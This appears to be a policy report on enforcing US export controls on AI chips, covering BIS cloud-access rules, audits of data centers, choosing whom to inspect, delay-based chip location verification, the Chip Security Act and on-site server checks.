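The exception protects recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies have long run on GPUs, but it is difficult to police. ByteDance, for example, recommends videos on TikTok and also trains large language models. According to Tan, it does some of that training on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The same GPUs can do both jobs, so a company could declare a recommender system and then train a chatbot without its provider seeing any change in the contract.

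BIS has not made clear how the exception fits with the transition. Katten notes that BIS's introduction to the rule appears to give providers serving recommender systems 90 days before they too need a license, while the rule itself exempts them. Until BIS clarifies this, a provider would be unwise to rely on the exception for a large customer.

### Two earlier designs

In January 2024 BIS proposed rules for American cloud providers. The rules would have covered data centers inside the United States as well. They would have required providers to identify their foreign customers by name, address, payment source and IP address, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to tell BIS when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

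BIS seems never to have put the proposal into force. In December 2024, The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) still called the rules "proposed" and said an update might come by the end of the year. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, the one that called for the training reports. Tan still described the cloud as a largely unregulated channel in May 2026.

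The proposal would have done little about a Chinese company renting from a Malaysian provider, because it applied to American providers and their resellers. But it would have given BIS regular reports from cloud providers about large training runs, which the November rule does not. An analyst comparing reports from several providers might notice that the same company was renting 500 GPUs from each of them. Under the November rule, providers and their suppliers mostly keep the evidence about customers until BIS asks for it.

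The second design was the Data Center Validated End User program, which BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* introduced in October 2024 to speed up exports to "preapproved trusted end users". Once an operator had gone through one thorough examination of its owners, security and customers, suppliers could send it AI chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, the operator had to report regularly to BIS and accept on-site reviews by US officials.

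In January 2025 BIS split the program in two. American and certain allied companies could apply for a universal authorization to build data centers in most of the world, while others could apply for authorization in a particular country. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a company with universal authorization had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the United States and certain partner countries. It could keep no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group.

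The November rule abolished the program, although the general Validated End User program for other goods remains. The abolition was probably a mistake as far as inspection goes. American officials cannot enter a data center in Johor at will, and the program gave the operator a commercial reason to let them in. Two years was too short to show how well the reviews worked, and a trusted operator could still have taken on an untrustworthy customer between visits. But BIS could have kept the on-site reviews and changed the rest.

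BIS can still get something similar through licenses. Most foreign-owned data centers in Malaysia and the four other high-risk countries now need a license for every new shipment of AI chips, and BIS could make access for auditors a condition. Tan notes that BIS already had the power to put conditions on cloud use into chip licenses but had historically not used it. The H200 terms for China, which include a list of remote users, are an early exception.

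### Can BIS regulate a service?

Export control law was written for goods, software and technology that move from one place to another. In 2009 BIS advised companies that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider sends the user no controlled item. BIS repeated this view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

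Congress has considered settling the matter with the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed the bill on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republicans and two Democrats as backers of the Senate version. The bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule in November, and if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate.

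Critics of the rule can therefore ask why BIS pressed for a new law if it already had the power. WilmerHale also sees signs of a split inside the government, because BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

BIS can reply that it is regulating the chips. The rule requires a license to export, reexport or transfer hardware for a certain use, and BIS has long restricted exports for particular uses, such as building missiles. The EAR also counts a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer, so the chip does not have to move. This argument is convincing for new sales, where a supplier ships hardware knowing what the buyer will do with it. It is weaker for a foreign provider that bought its chips years ago without a license and has now accepted a new customer, because BIS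 is then controlling something much like a service.

BIS's weakest claim is that the control on chips "for" a restricted company has covered a data center's main remote user since 2023. It invites companies that broke the rule to disclose it. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable". A provider could point to the advice of 2009 and 2014, and to the many people in Washington who called remote access a loophole. Katten sensibly suggests that companies talk to a lawyer before disclosing anything, but this will mean that BIS learns less about earlier deals.

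Winning the argument over authority would still leave a gap inside the United States. The National Law Review points out that chips in an American data center have not been exported, so the text of the November rule does not apply to them. A Shanghai company that loses access to GPUs in Johor could try to rent some in Virginia. Tan had warned that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage this. The Remote Access Security Act would cover both foreign and American data centers.

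One argument for leaving the gap open is that Chinese companies renting computing power in American data centers may reveal something about their work, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies obtain information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies have preferred to rent in Southeast Asia. If so, the companies with the most sensitive work will avoid American data centers, and the agencies will mostly learn about the others.

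Tan also argues against cloud controls more generally, saying they could invite Chinese retaliation, use up one-time leverage, and lead foreign data centers to buy Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork. The last risk is not immediate, because China has a severe shortage of AI chips to export, but it would become more serious if that changed.

### Customers' privacy

Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what their customers run, although Tan notes they have the technical ability to do so. Their reluctance is understandable, because a hospital's GPUs may be processing patients' scans and an AI developer's may hold a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

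In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 also limits what a provider may disclose. The act covers companies that offer storage or computer processing to the public. Without the customer's consent, a legal order or another exception, they may not give the contents of a customer's data to anyone or give records about the customer to the government. Investigators need only a subpoena to get a customer's name, address, connection times, network addresses and source of payment, but they normally need a warrant for the contents.

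A provider that sent BIS a monthly list of its customers could violate this law. The simplest solution is to get customers' consent through a contract clause that lets an auditor see account and usage records and report possible violations to BIS. A business that refuses can rent from another provider. Critics may say that consent is hardly free if every provider has the same clause. Congress could avoid this objection by creating an explicit exception for account records, with limits on how the government may use them.

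A private auditor would also help, because the act lets providers give account records, but not contents, to someone outside the government, but a court might treat an auditor that works on BIS's orders as part of the government. The act probably matters little for a Malaysian-owned data center in Johor, where the obstacles would be Malaysian privacy law and the provider's promises to its customers.

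An auditor can answer most of the questions without opening a customer's files or learning what the customer typed or trained. The 12 million limit depends on how many chips a customer can use and who the customer is. The provider's allocation logs record the GPUs assigned to each account, and the contract, ownership records and payments identify the customer.

Usage records can also indicate roughly what kind of work a customer is doing. A company training a large model typically keeps hundreds or thousands of GPUs steadily busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. A company serving a chatbot to the public uses more power during the day than at night. Electricity meters and network counters pick up these patterns without recording any content.

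The patterns help much less with the recommender exception, because training a large recommender system can look similar to training a language model. To confirm that a customer uses its chips "exclusively" for recommendations, an auditor would need to see the software. The customer could show it to an independent specialist on the provider's premises, and the specialist would tell BIS only whether the system qualified. A customer that found this too intrusive could apply for a license instead.

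### A cloud audit in practice

A hypothetical cloud provider in Johor has one data center and 2,000 H100s. This example assumes that BIS adds separate restricted customers together. The provider gives an auditor the following list of accounts.

| Account | H100s | TPP (millions) | Restricted customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian bank | 200 | 3.2 | No |
| Singapore AI company | 680 | 10.8 | No |
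| Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company | 480 | 7.6 | Yes |
| Hong Kong game studio | 160 | 2.5 | Yes, the EAR treats Hong Kong as part of China |
| Reseller of GPU time | 320 | 5.1 | Unknown |
| Not in use | 160 | 2.5 | None |

The two restricted customers together have 640 H100s, or 10.1 million TPP, so the provider appears to be within the limit. They use 32 percent of the data center, so the older test, which covers use of more than half, does not apply either.

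The auditor starts with the customer files, comparing the owners the provider recorded for each company with those listed in a public register. The date of the last check matters as much as the result. If the provider checked the Singapore company when it signed up in 2024 and never again, a Beijing investor could have bought it since. The company's 10.8 million TPP would then count toward the limit and put the provider far over it. A provider could reduce this risk by checking its largest customers every few months and requiring them to report any change of owner.

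The auditor would next check who pays for each account. If the bank pays for its own account, there is little more to ask. If a company in Shenzhen has been paying the Singapore company's bills, the auditor would want to see the contract between them, because the Singapore company may be training a model for the Shenzhen company.

Log-in records are weaker evidence. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore, and an honest customer's engineer may log in from Shanghai while visiting family. Still, users sometimes forget to turn on the VPN. An account deserves a closer look if its users occasionally log in from China, work Chinese office hours and write to technical support in Chinese, especially if its files describe a business with no connection to China.

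The auditor also compares the allocation logs with the list. The list might show the accounts only on the day of the audit, while the logs show that the Hong Kong studio had 320 GPUs for two weeks in August. That would have brought the restricted customers to 800 H100s, or 12.7 million TPP. Providers would need to keep the logs long enough for an annual audit, or at least record each account's highest allocation each month.

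A dishonest provider could leave an account off the list and alter the logs to match. The auditor can check for this using electricity readings. The 160 supposedly unused GPUs fill 20 servers, which would draw about 200 kilowatts at full load and much less when idle. If the meters for those racks show close to 200 kilowatts month after month, somebody is using the GPUs. The auditor should get the readings from the building's operator or the power company where possible, because the provider could alter its own.

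In many data centers, the provider rents out whole servers and cannot see what happens inside them, but it still knows which servers it assigned to whom. If the operator provides only space and power, the auditor would have to get the customer accounts from the operator's tenants.

The reseller of GPU time is the hardest customer to audit, because the provider has only one contract, one monthly payment and one set of log-ins for it, however many companies are using the 320 GPUs. If a start-up in Shanghai rents half of them, the restricted total rises to 800 H100s and the provider needs a license. Only the reseller's records would show this, so the provider's contract should require the reseller to open its customer list to the auditor and to impose the same duty on anyone it sublets to. If the reseller refuses, the auditor can count all 320 GPUs as restricted, which raises the total to 960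 H100s, or 15.2 million TPP. The provider would then have to get a license or cut the reseller off.

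## Choosing whom to inspect

An audit like the one in Johor could take several people a week or more, so an agency with a few dozen inspectors would have to choose which firms to audit. It could visit firms in turn, pick them at random or go where something looks wrong.

### A cycle, a draw or a trigger

Under a fixed cycle, inspectors visit every firm at set intervals, as ATF must do with explosives businesses. No firm can complain that the agency has singled it out, and the agency overlooks no firm if it keeps to the schedule. But a smuggler can work out when the visit is due and prepare for it. And if a firm's first inspection comes three years after it registers, a shell company that closes before then will never be inspected.

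With a random draw, a firm has the same chance of a visit every year, even if inspectors came last month. An agency that visits 100 of 1,000 firms at random can also estimate how common violations are in the whole trade, because nothing about the firms influenced which ones were chosen. But most of the visits go to honest firms.

With a risk trigger, inspectors visit a firm because of data, a report or a tip. This method should find more violations per visit than the other two if the trigger points to the firms that break the rules. That assumption needs testing. ATF and BIS both choose many of their inspections by risk, and neither had tested it when auditors checked.

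### ATF's list of 100 dealers

ATF's main indicator is the number of crime guns that police trace back to a dealer. It also looks at "time to crime", the time between a gun's sale and its recovery by police. A pistol recovered three months after its sale was probably bought for someone else, while one recovered after 15 years may have had several owners. Other indicators are thefts from the shop, customers who fail the background check and traces linked to gangs. Reports of multiple sales can show which shops traffickers may be using.

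ATF also receives tips, sometimes from one dealer about another. In 2018 a landlord told ATF that a dealer he had evicted had left behind 53 unregistered machine guns or unmarked receivers (the part of a gun that legally counts as the firearm). ATF had found violations at this shop in 2013, 2015 and 2017. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General worried that without the landlord's tip, ATF might never have heard about the eviction or the guns.

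Since fiscal 2010, ATF has used these indicators to compile a yearly list called the Top 100. Each of its 25 field divisions picks the four dealers it considers most at risk and explains its choice, and the inspections are compulsory. Each division weighs the indicators as it sees fit, without a formula, because a sign of trafficking in Texas may mean little in Vermont.

The auditors checked the lists for fiscal 2018 to 2021, which named 397 dealers. ATF inspected 362 of them, with these results:

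| Outcome | Dealers |
|---|---|
| No violations | 68 |
| Report of violations only | 140 |
| Warning letter | 98 |
| Warning conference | 32 |
| Recommendation to revoke the license | 4 |
| Out of business | 19 |
| No recommendation, because of a criminal investigation | 1 |

Of these inspections, 76 percent led to an outcome based on violations, compared with 33 percent of all inspections between October 2010 and February 2022, so the list works well by this measure.

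The Top 100 selection looks less effective at finding serious violations. The auditors found that its mix of outcomes was broadly similar to that of inspections in general. ATF recommended revoking the license in 1.1 percent of the Top 100 inspections and 0.53 percent of all inspections, but the Top 100 figure represents only four cases, too few to tell whether the difference is real.

The size of the dealers may explain part of the gap between 76 and 33 percent. A shop that sells 5,000 guns a year will have more of them traced than a shop that sells 50, even if both are equally careful. It also has 100 times as many forms on which to make a mistake. The auditors did not adjust for size in their comparison, so some shops may be on the list partly because they are big.

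Another explanation, which an ATF official gave the auditors, is that a dealer can follow every rule and still sell many guns that end up at crime scenes, for example by selling to straw purchasers. If so, the list may be identifying the right shops, but inspectors then look there for paperwork errors that have little to do with trafficking.

ATF could have tested these explanations by comparing the dealers on the list with randomly chosen dealers of a similar size. But it had never reviewed the results of the Top 100 inspections or kept any evidence that the indicators work. Officials said they considered the indicators self-evident after so many years of use. The Inspector General recommended a regular process for assessing the indicators.

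The indicators do at least help ATF find dealers it has neglected. One ATF intelligence center picked out 14 dealers by their time to crime, and five of them had gone nine years or more without an inspection.

### How BIS picks its end-use checks

Without crime scenes to learn from, BIS specialists search shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for suspicious exports, and officers posted abroad then visit the buyers. The Commerce Department inspector general's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined how the specialists chose which buyers to have visited.

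A BIS document sets out the agency's priorities for selecting checks, but most of the eight specialists the auditors interviewed did not know about it or did not use it. One searched for exports from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. Only some mentioned looking into the history of the companies involved. None made a risk assessment for their region or recorded why they had picked one shipment over another.

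They did most of this by hand, with search filters and spreadsheets, in databases of millions of shipping records. The systems could not alert them when a shipment showed a red flag. New specialists who lacked clearance for some databases worked from spreadsheets prepared by colleagues. A senior BIS official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack." The auditors had reported similar problems in 2020, and BIS had responded with guides that explained how to enter data but not how to find a risky shipment.

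*Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, written by the Washington think tank CSIS soon after the October 2022 chip controls, described analysts who relied mainly on Google and Excel. It argued that better software could make them five to ten times as productive. In its hypothetical example, software flags an Eastern European "tractor manufacturer" that has the same phone number as a supplier of engines to the Russian military. But the paper also reported that analysts were already finding more suspicious companies than BIS had staff to visit, so better software alone would mostly lengthen the queue.

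The auditors calculated that BIS checks less than 1 percent of the items exported each year. BIS's objection to this figure is reasonable, because most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and goods such as soybeans don't need checking. The share of AI chip shipments that BIS checks would be far more informative, but the audit does not include it.

BIS instead cited its results as evidence that the checks were effective. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, nearly 20 percent had a bad outcome. But only 38 of these found signs of a violation. Officers could not complete the other 94, for example because the company would not cooperate or they could not find it. There is also no rate for randomly chosen checks to compare the 20 percent with. A random rate of 3 percent would mean the specialists chose very well, while 18 percent would mean they did little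 better than chance.

The audit covered Russia and Belarus up to September 2023, so it is not direct evidence of how BIS selects checks on AI chips in 2026. Some of the problems probably affected chips too, because the same office runs end-use checks for all goods, using the same case system and priorities document. Specialists learned about rule changes, including the October 2022 chip controls, by email. BIS has since agreed to define a method for selecting checks and says it is introducing automated tools as money becomes available.

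AI chips should also be easier to search for than the cheap electronic parts Russian arms makers want, which thousands of companies sell, often in small packages. A large order for AI servers stands out by its price and usually starts with one of a few server builders. If BIS received serial numbers and monthly reports from dealers, a specialist could review every large order instead of searching millions of records.

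### Triggers for AI chips

The table lists some triggers that a chip inspectorate could use. Each of them will also flag honest firms.

| Trigger | Data the agency needs | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More servers delivered to a site than it can power | Delivery addresses from all sellers, the site's power supply | The site is expanding |
| A new company places a large order | Company registers, sales reports | It is a well-funded start-up |
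| The buyer shares a phone number, address or director with a restricted company | Company registers, restricted-party lists | They use the same accountant |
| The seller's and buyer's records disagree | Reports from both, with serial numbers | The servers are in transit |
| The owner never makes a warranty claim or contacts the manufacturer's software services | The manufacturer's support records | Someone else maintains the servers |
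| The chips fail a location check or stop responding | Location readings, registered addresses | The network is faulty |
| An insider reports the firm | A safe way to report | The insider has a grudge |

A central agency can sometimes spot a problem that no single seller could. Suppose three resellers each deliver 100 servers to the same data center, which has a 1.2-megawatt power supply. Each reseller confirms that the site can run 100 servers, which need about one megawatt. But the 300 servers together need about three megawatts, so most of them must be switched off or somewhere else. Only someone with all three delivery records would notice this.

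A buyer's recent founding is a weak reason to inspect it unless its order is also large. Former officials told CSIS that the Russian and Chinese militaries can sometimes set up a shell company in days, while uncovering one may take years. To catch such a company before it disappears, an agency has to receive sales data within weeks and act on it quickly.

Missing warranty claims are a clue because an owner who has smuggled chips into China can hardly send a broken one back to the manufacturer. Whether a lack of claims is suspicious depends on how many chips the owner has. In their paper on verification, Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, an owner of 8,000 GPUs would expect about 36 replacements a year, and a year without any would be very odd. An owner of 320 GPUs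 would expect only one or two, and would have roughly a one in four chance of needing none. So this trigger could work for large buyers but would be nearly useless for small ones.

People who work in the trade can report things that no database contains. A warehouse worker may have seen colleagues peel off serial-number labels, and a data center's landlord may know that a tenant's racks are empty. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House. The bill would pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of any fine that their information led to, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report.

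On a fine of $10 million, the reward would be $1 million to $3 million, much more than a warehouse worker earns. But the reward comes out of fines that BIS collects. A shell company in Malaysia may have no money left by the time BIS penalizes it, so the person who took the risk of reporting it could get nothing. A small fixed reward for a tip that leads inspectors to missing chips would solve this.

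### Measuring where a chip is

A location check could be the most useful trigger because it directly tests whether a chip is still where its owner says it is. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains that GPS is poorly suited to this because people can fake its signals, which often don't get through data center walls. The leading alternative is delay-based location verification, which uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

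A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs its response with a secret key built into it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The chip cannot be farther away than light could have traveled there and back in that time:

maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2

Suppose a chip is registered in Johor and the landmark is in Singapore. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the response arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away (4 × 300 ÷ 2). Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, and a signal would need at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back, so the chip is not in Shenzhen. A smuggler could not get around this by having a computer in Johor relay the messages to Shenzhen, because the messages would still have to travel there and back.

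If the response takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 kilometers. It might be in Shenzhen, or in Johor on a slow network, so only a fast response clears a chip. This is what Grunewald means in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* when he says that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes narrowing down a chip's location by combining the delays from several landmark servers. Each delay limits the chip to a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The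 Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for such checks, puts it at about 50 miles. Either is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to reliably distinguish Johor Bahru from Singapore, across the strait.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Even the top of that range is less than the price of 500 H100s. Developers have already built a rough version of the firmware for the H100.

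An owner could try to cheat by delaying the responses, but AI Frontiers points out that the chip's possible location would then cover a suspiciously large area, perhaps the whole globe. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could use private fiber-optic lines to make a distant chip seem closer. This should work only if the operator has assumed that signals travel at ordinary internet speeds, which are well below the speed of light. Basing the calculation on the speed of light prevents this, but gives a less precise location. Hacking a landmark server or extracting the chip's secret key would defeat the check altogether, but both are hard.

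The larger problem is that the method misses some kinds of diversion. A chip in a crate does not respond, so diversion between the factory and the data center goes unnoticed until the chip fails to appear where it should. A smuggler can also keep the chips off the internet, and the method does nothing about remote diversion.

For these reasons, a location check is better used to prompt an inspection than to prove a violation. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking location first, then using video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. An agency should look at groups of chips, because single chips often stop responding for ordinary reasons, such as a server repair or a firewall change. If 300 GPUs at the same site stop responding in the same week, an inspector should visit to find out why.

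Nvidia has started to introduce such a system. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require "neoclouds" (young cloud providers that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates a chip's location from communication delays and data the server sends. The software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, but Megaspeed alone had imported more than that.

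Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or what will happen to customers who refuse (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). The requirement also seems to leave out resellers and ordinary companies that own GPUs. Nvidia describes the tool as a way to verify chips during BIS audits, but to trigger an audit, the readings would have to reach BIS before it decides whom to audit. Preferably, Nvidia would not choose which readings to pass on, since a missing chip may embarrass the company that sold it.

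### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some kind of check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a version in March 2026. On December 3, 2026, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to put it in the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law. It had not become law by December 5, when lawmakers were still arguing over other parts of the bill (Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*).

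The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that go abroad. The mechanism does not have to be part of the chip. The House Rules Committee's July 2025 draft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists options that include location checks by landmark server, periodic audits at the buyer's site, and periodic certificates from an American company that all its chips are accounted for. The committee's 2026 version also leaves the choice to Commerce. The bill does not require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area.

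An inspector would learn far more from some of these options than from others. A certificate is another document from a company with an interest in the answer, while a location reading comes from the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, which could give a smuggler time to prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is a good one, and Commerce could address it when it writes the rules.

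The requirement applies to chips that someone exports, reexports or transfers, so chips already in foreign data centers would seem to fall outside it until they move, unless Commerce finds a way to include them. Nvidia could reach many of these older chips with a software update. An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking chips was untested and perhaps technically infeasible, but Nvidia's own announcement has made that argument hard to sustain.

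### Twelve smugglers among 110 suspects

Even a good trigger will mostly point to honest firms, because most firms are honest. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 resellers divert chips. A trigger flags 60 percent of these 20 and, by mistake, 10 percent of the 980 others. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

| | Divert chips | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 98 | 110 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 882 | 890 |
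| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 12 of the 110 flagged resellers, or 11 percent, are diverting chips, so if the agency inspects them all, most inspections will find nothing wrong. The trigger is still useful, because 110 resellers picked at random would include about two diverters.

The agency should not treat a flag as proof either. If it suspended every flagged reseller's shipments until an inspector had visited, it would hold up 98 honest businesses. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that he worried about the new US rules "vilifying an entire region". A trigger that relies heavily on a buyer's country or its owners' nationality would deserve the same complaint.

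To spare honest firms, the agency can run a second, cheaper check on the flagged resellers, such as a request for documents or a video tour. If this check is as accurate as the trigger and its errors are independent of the trigger's, it will flag about seven of the 12 diverters and ten of the 98 honest resellers. The agency can then visit these 17 first, since about 40 percent of them are diverting chips. It should still visit the other 93 when it can, because about five of them are diverters. In practice the gain would be smaller, since a smuggler who has prepared for one check has often prepared for the other.

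If the agency visits only flagged firms, the eight diverters that the trigger missed will escape inspection, and they may well be the most careful smugglers. The trigger is also likely to miss more diverters as smugglers learn what the agency looks for.

After visiting the 110 flagged firms, the agency would know that it had found 12 diverters, but not whether eight or 80 remained among the other 890. If it also visited 100 of those 890 at random, it would find about one diverter on average if there were eight, and about nine if there were 80. Finding nine would show that the trigger was missing most of the smuggling. A sample of this size could not distinguish eight from 16, but it would be enough to reveal a trigger that had stopped working. ATF and BIS lack this kind of comparison.

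### Experiments on choosing inspections

There are no experiments on inspecting chip dealers, but researchers have run or found several in other fields.

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied California's workplace safety agency, which chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. The study compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent and their cost by 26 percent at the inspected workplaces, relative to the others. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales or put firms out of business.

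The random choice makes this much stronger evidence than the studies of gun dealers, because the inspected workplaces did not differ systematically from the rest. It suggests that an inspection can change how a firm behaves even when nobody suspected it of anything. But most employers do not want their workers to get hurt, and may only need someone to point out a hazard. An inspection might similarly improve a reseller who never bothered with customer checks, but it will not change one who is paid to send servers to Shenzhen.

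*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) examines whether the federal safety agency, OSHA, could better choose which workplaces to inspect. OSHA had a program that picked workplaces partly at random from those with high injury rates. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9 percent. The researchers used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, and estimated that targeting those workplaces would have prevented about twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections. Inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

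So good targeting can achieve as much as doubling the number of inspectors. But OSHA had two advantages that BIS lacks. Employers reported injuries every year, which gave the researchers an outcome to predict, whereas smugglers do not report their shipments. And the researchers could measure what an inspection achieved only because OSHA had chosen workplaces partly at random.

An experiment in India is less encouraging for random inspections. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat to increase inspections at a randomly chosen half of 960 factories. These factories were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution limits. But the extra inspections did not uncover more of the worst polluters or lead to more costly penalties, and average pollution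 did not fall significantly.

The researchers' explanation is that officials already had a good idea of which factories were the worst and used their discretionary visits to inspect them. The extra random visits mostly turned up smaller violations, which the regulator rarely punished. Local knowledge can be very valuable, but officials in Gujarat had dealt with the same factories for years, and factories are hard to hide. BIS had 11 export control officers abroad during the period of the Russia audit, and they cannot have known the resellers of Southeast Asia nearly as well.

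An agency new to inspecting the chip trade should probably spend most of its visits on flagged firms and keep perhaps a quarter for firms drawn at random, including some it has just inspected. The draw could give large firms a higher chance of selection, because they could divert more chips. The agency should record why it chose each firm, so that after two or three years it can compare the results of flagged and random visits and drop the triggers that do no better than random selection.

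Some random checks can be done remotely. Avellar and Grunewald propose tracing the papers of a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final data center, which would at least catch clumsy forgeries. They also suggest picking a few serial numbers at random and giving the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to the nearest US embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips are in Shenzhen would have trouble getting the right ones back in time. Failure to deliver would trigger an inspection.

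Data centers already replace faulty GPUs, so removing one or two more should not disrupt them much, and BIS could lend them replacements. Removing GPUs from the newest racks would be harder because they share boards and liquid cooling with other processors. The embassy would also need secure storage and someone who can recognize a fake, since a smuggler could put the right serial number on the wrong chip. Above all, BIS would need a registry of serial numbers and owners to select chips from, which it does not yet have.

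## Carrying out an inspection and deciding how many are enough

Suppose an agency inspects a data center near Kuala Lumpur whose operator bought 900 servers with eight H100s each. The inspectors want to know whether all 7,200 GPUs are there and are the ones the operator bought. A careful visit might take two inspectors two or three days, and they can do some of the most useful work beforehand.

### Before the visit

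Before an end-use check, BIS specialists ask the exporter for documents. According to the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audited the checks on Russia and Belarus, the specialists try to get the export license and its conditions, the export declaration, the waybill, the purchase order or invoice, and a description or pictures of the product. They are not required to get any of these.

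For AI chips, inspectors also need a list of the serial numbers of the eight GPUs originally installed in each server. As in a reconciliation, this list should come from the server builder, not the operator. The manufacturer's repair records are also useful because they explain why some GPUs no longer match the original list. The power company can supply a year of electricity readings.

BIS normally gives notice of an inspection. Its specialists notify the foreign government, the company or both, and the officer arranges the visit through the US embassy. Some notice is hard to avoid, because American officials have no right to enter a building in, for example, Malaysia. The notice helps honest operators find their paperwork, but it also lets smugglers fill empty racks before the officer arrives.

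Inspectors can partly make up for giving advance notice by looking for evidence that predates it. AI servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that records when the machine starts, stops or overheats. If the records of 200 servers begin two days before the visit, inspectors should ask the operator why. An operator could wipe the records, but 200 blank ones would be just as suspicious. If the servers were first switched on just before the visit, the power company's readings should also show a jump in electricity use at that time.

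### Counting and testing the servers

The inspectors first count every server by scanning the barcode on each case. At a minute per server, 900 servers take 15 hours, or about a day for two people. The count exposes the simplest kind of diversion, in which servers are removed and not replaced. It also turns up servers that are not on the builder's list, which may belong to another company or may be there only for the day.

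The inspectors then test a random sample more closely. They have a laptop pick 57 serial numbers from the builder's list and ask to see those servers. They use the list because a missing server could never be picked from the racks. The laptop should pick the numbers on site so that the operator cannot prepare those servers in advance. If the operator says one of them is out for repair, the inspectors ask for the repair order and call the repair shop.

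A label on the case is weak evidence of what the hardware is. In the Gatekeeper case, an undercover agent watched workers replace Nvidia's labels with fictitious ones, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Genuine labels removed this way could also be put on fake servers.

It is better to ask the running machine. Nvidia's driver software can list the serial number of every GPU in a server, and a script could collect all 7,200 numbers in minutes. But the operator controls that software and could make it print whatever the builder's list says. For the 57 sampled servers, the inspectors should therefore do the following:

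- have the operator move any customer's work to other machines, as it would before a repair
- unplug the server from the network and start it from the inspectors' own drive
- send each GPU a random number, which it signs with its built-in secret key
- run a short calculation to see whether the GPU is as fast as an H100 should be.

The manufacturer can then confirm which chip signed each response. Unplugging the network cable prevents a fake server from passing the random number to the real chip in Shenzhen and returning its answer. Chips older than the H100 generally cannot sign this way, so inspectors would have to rely on the driver and the speed test for those.

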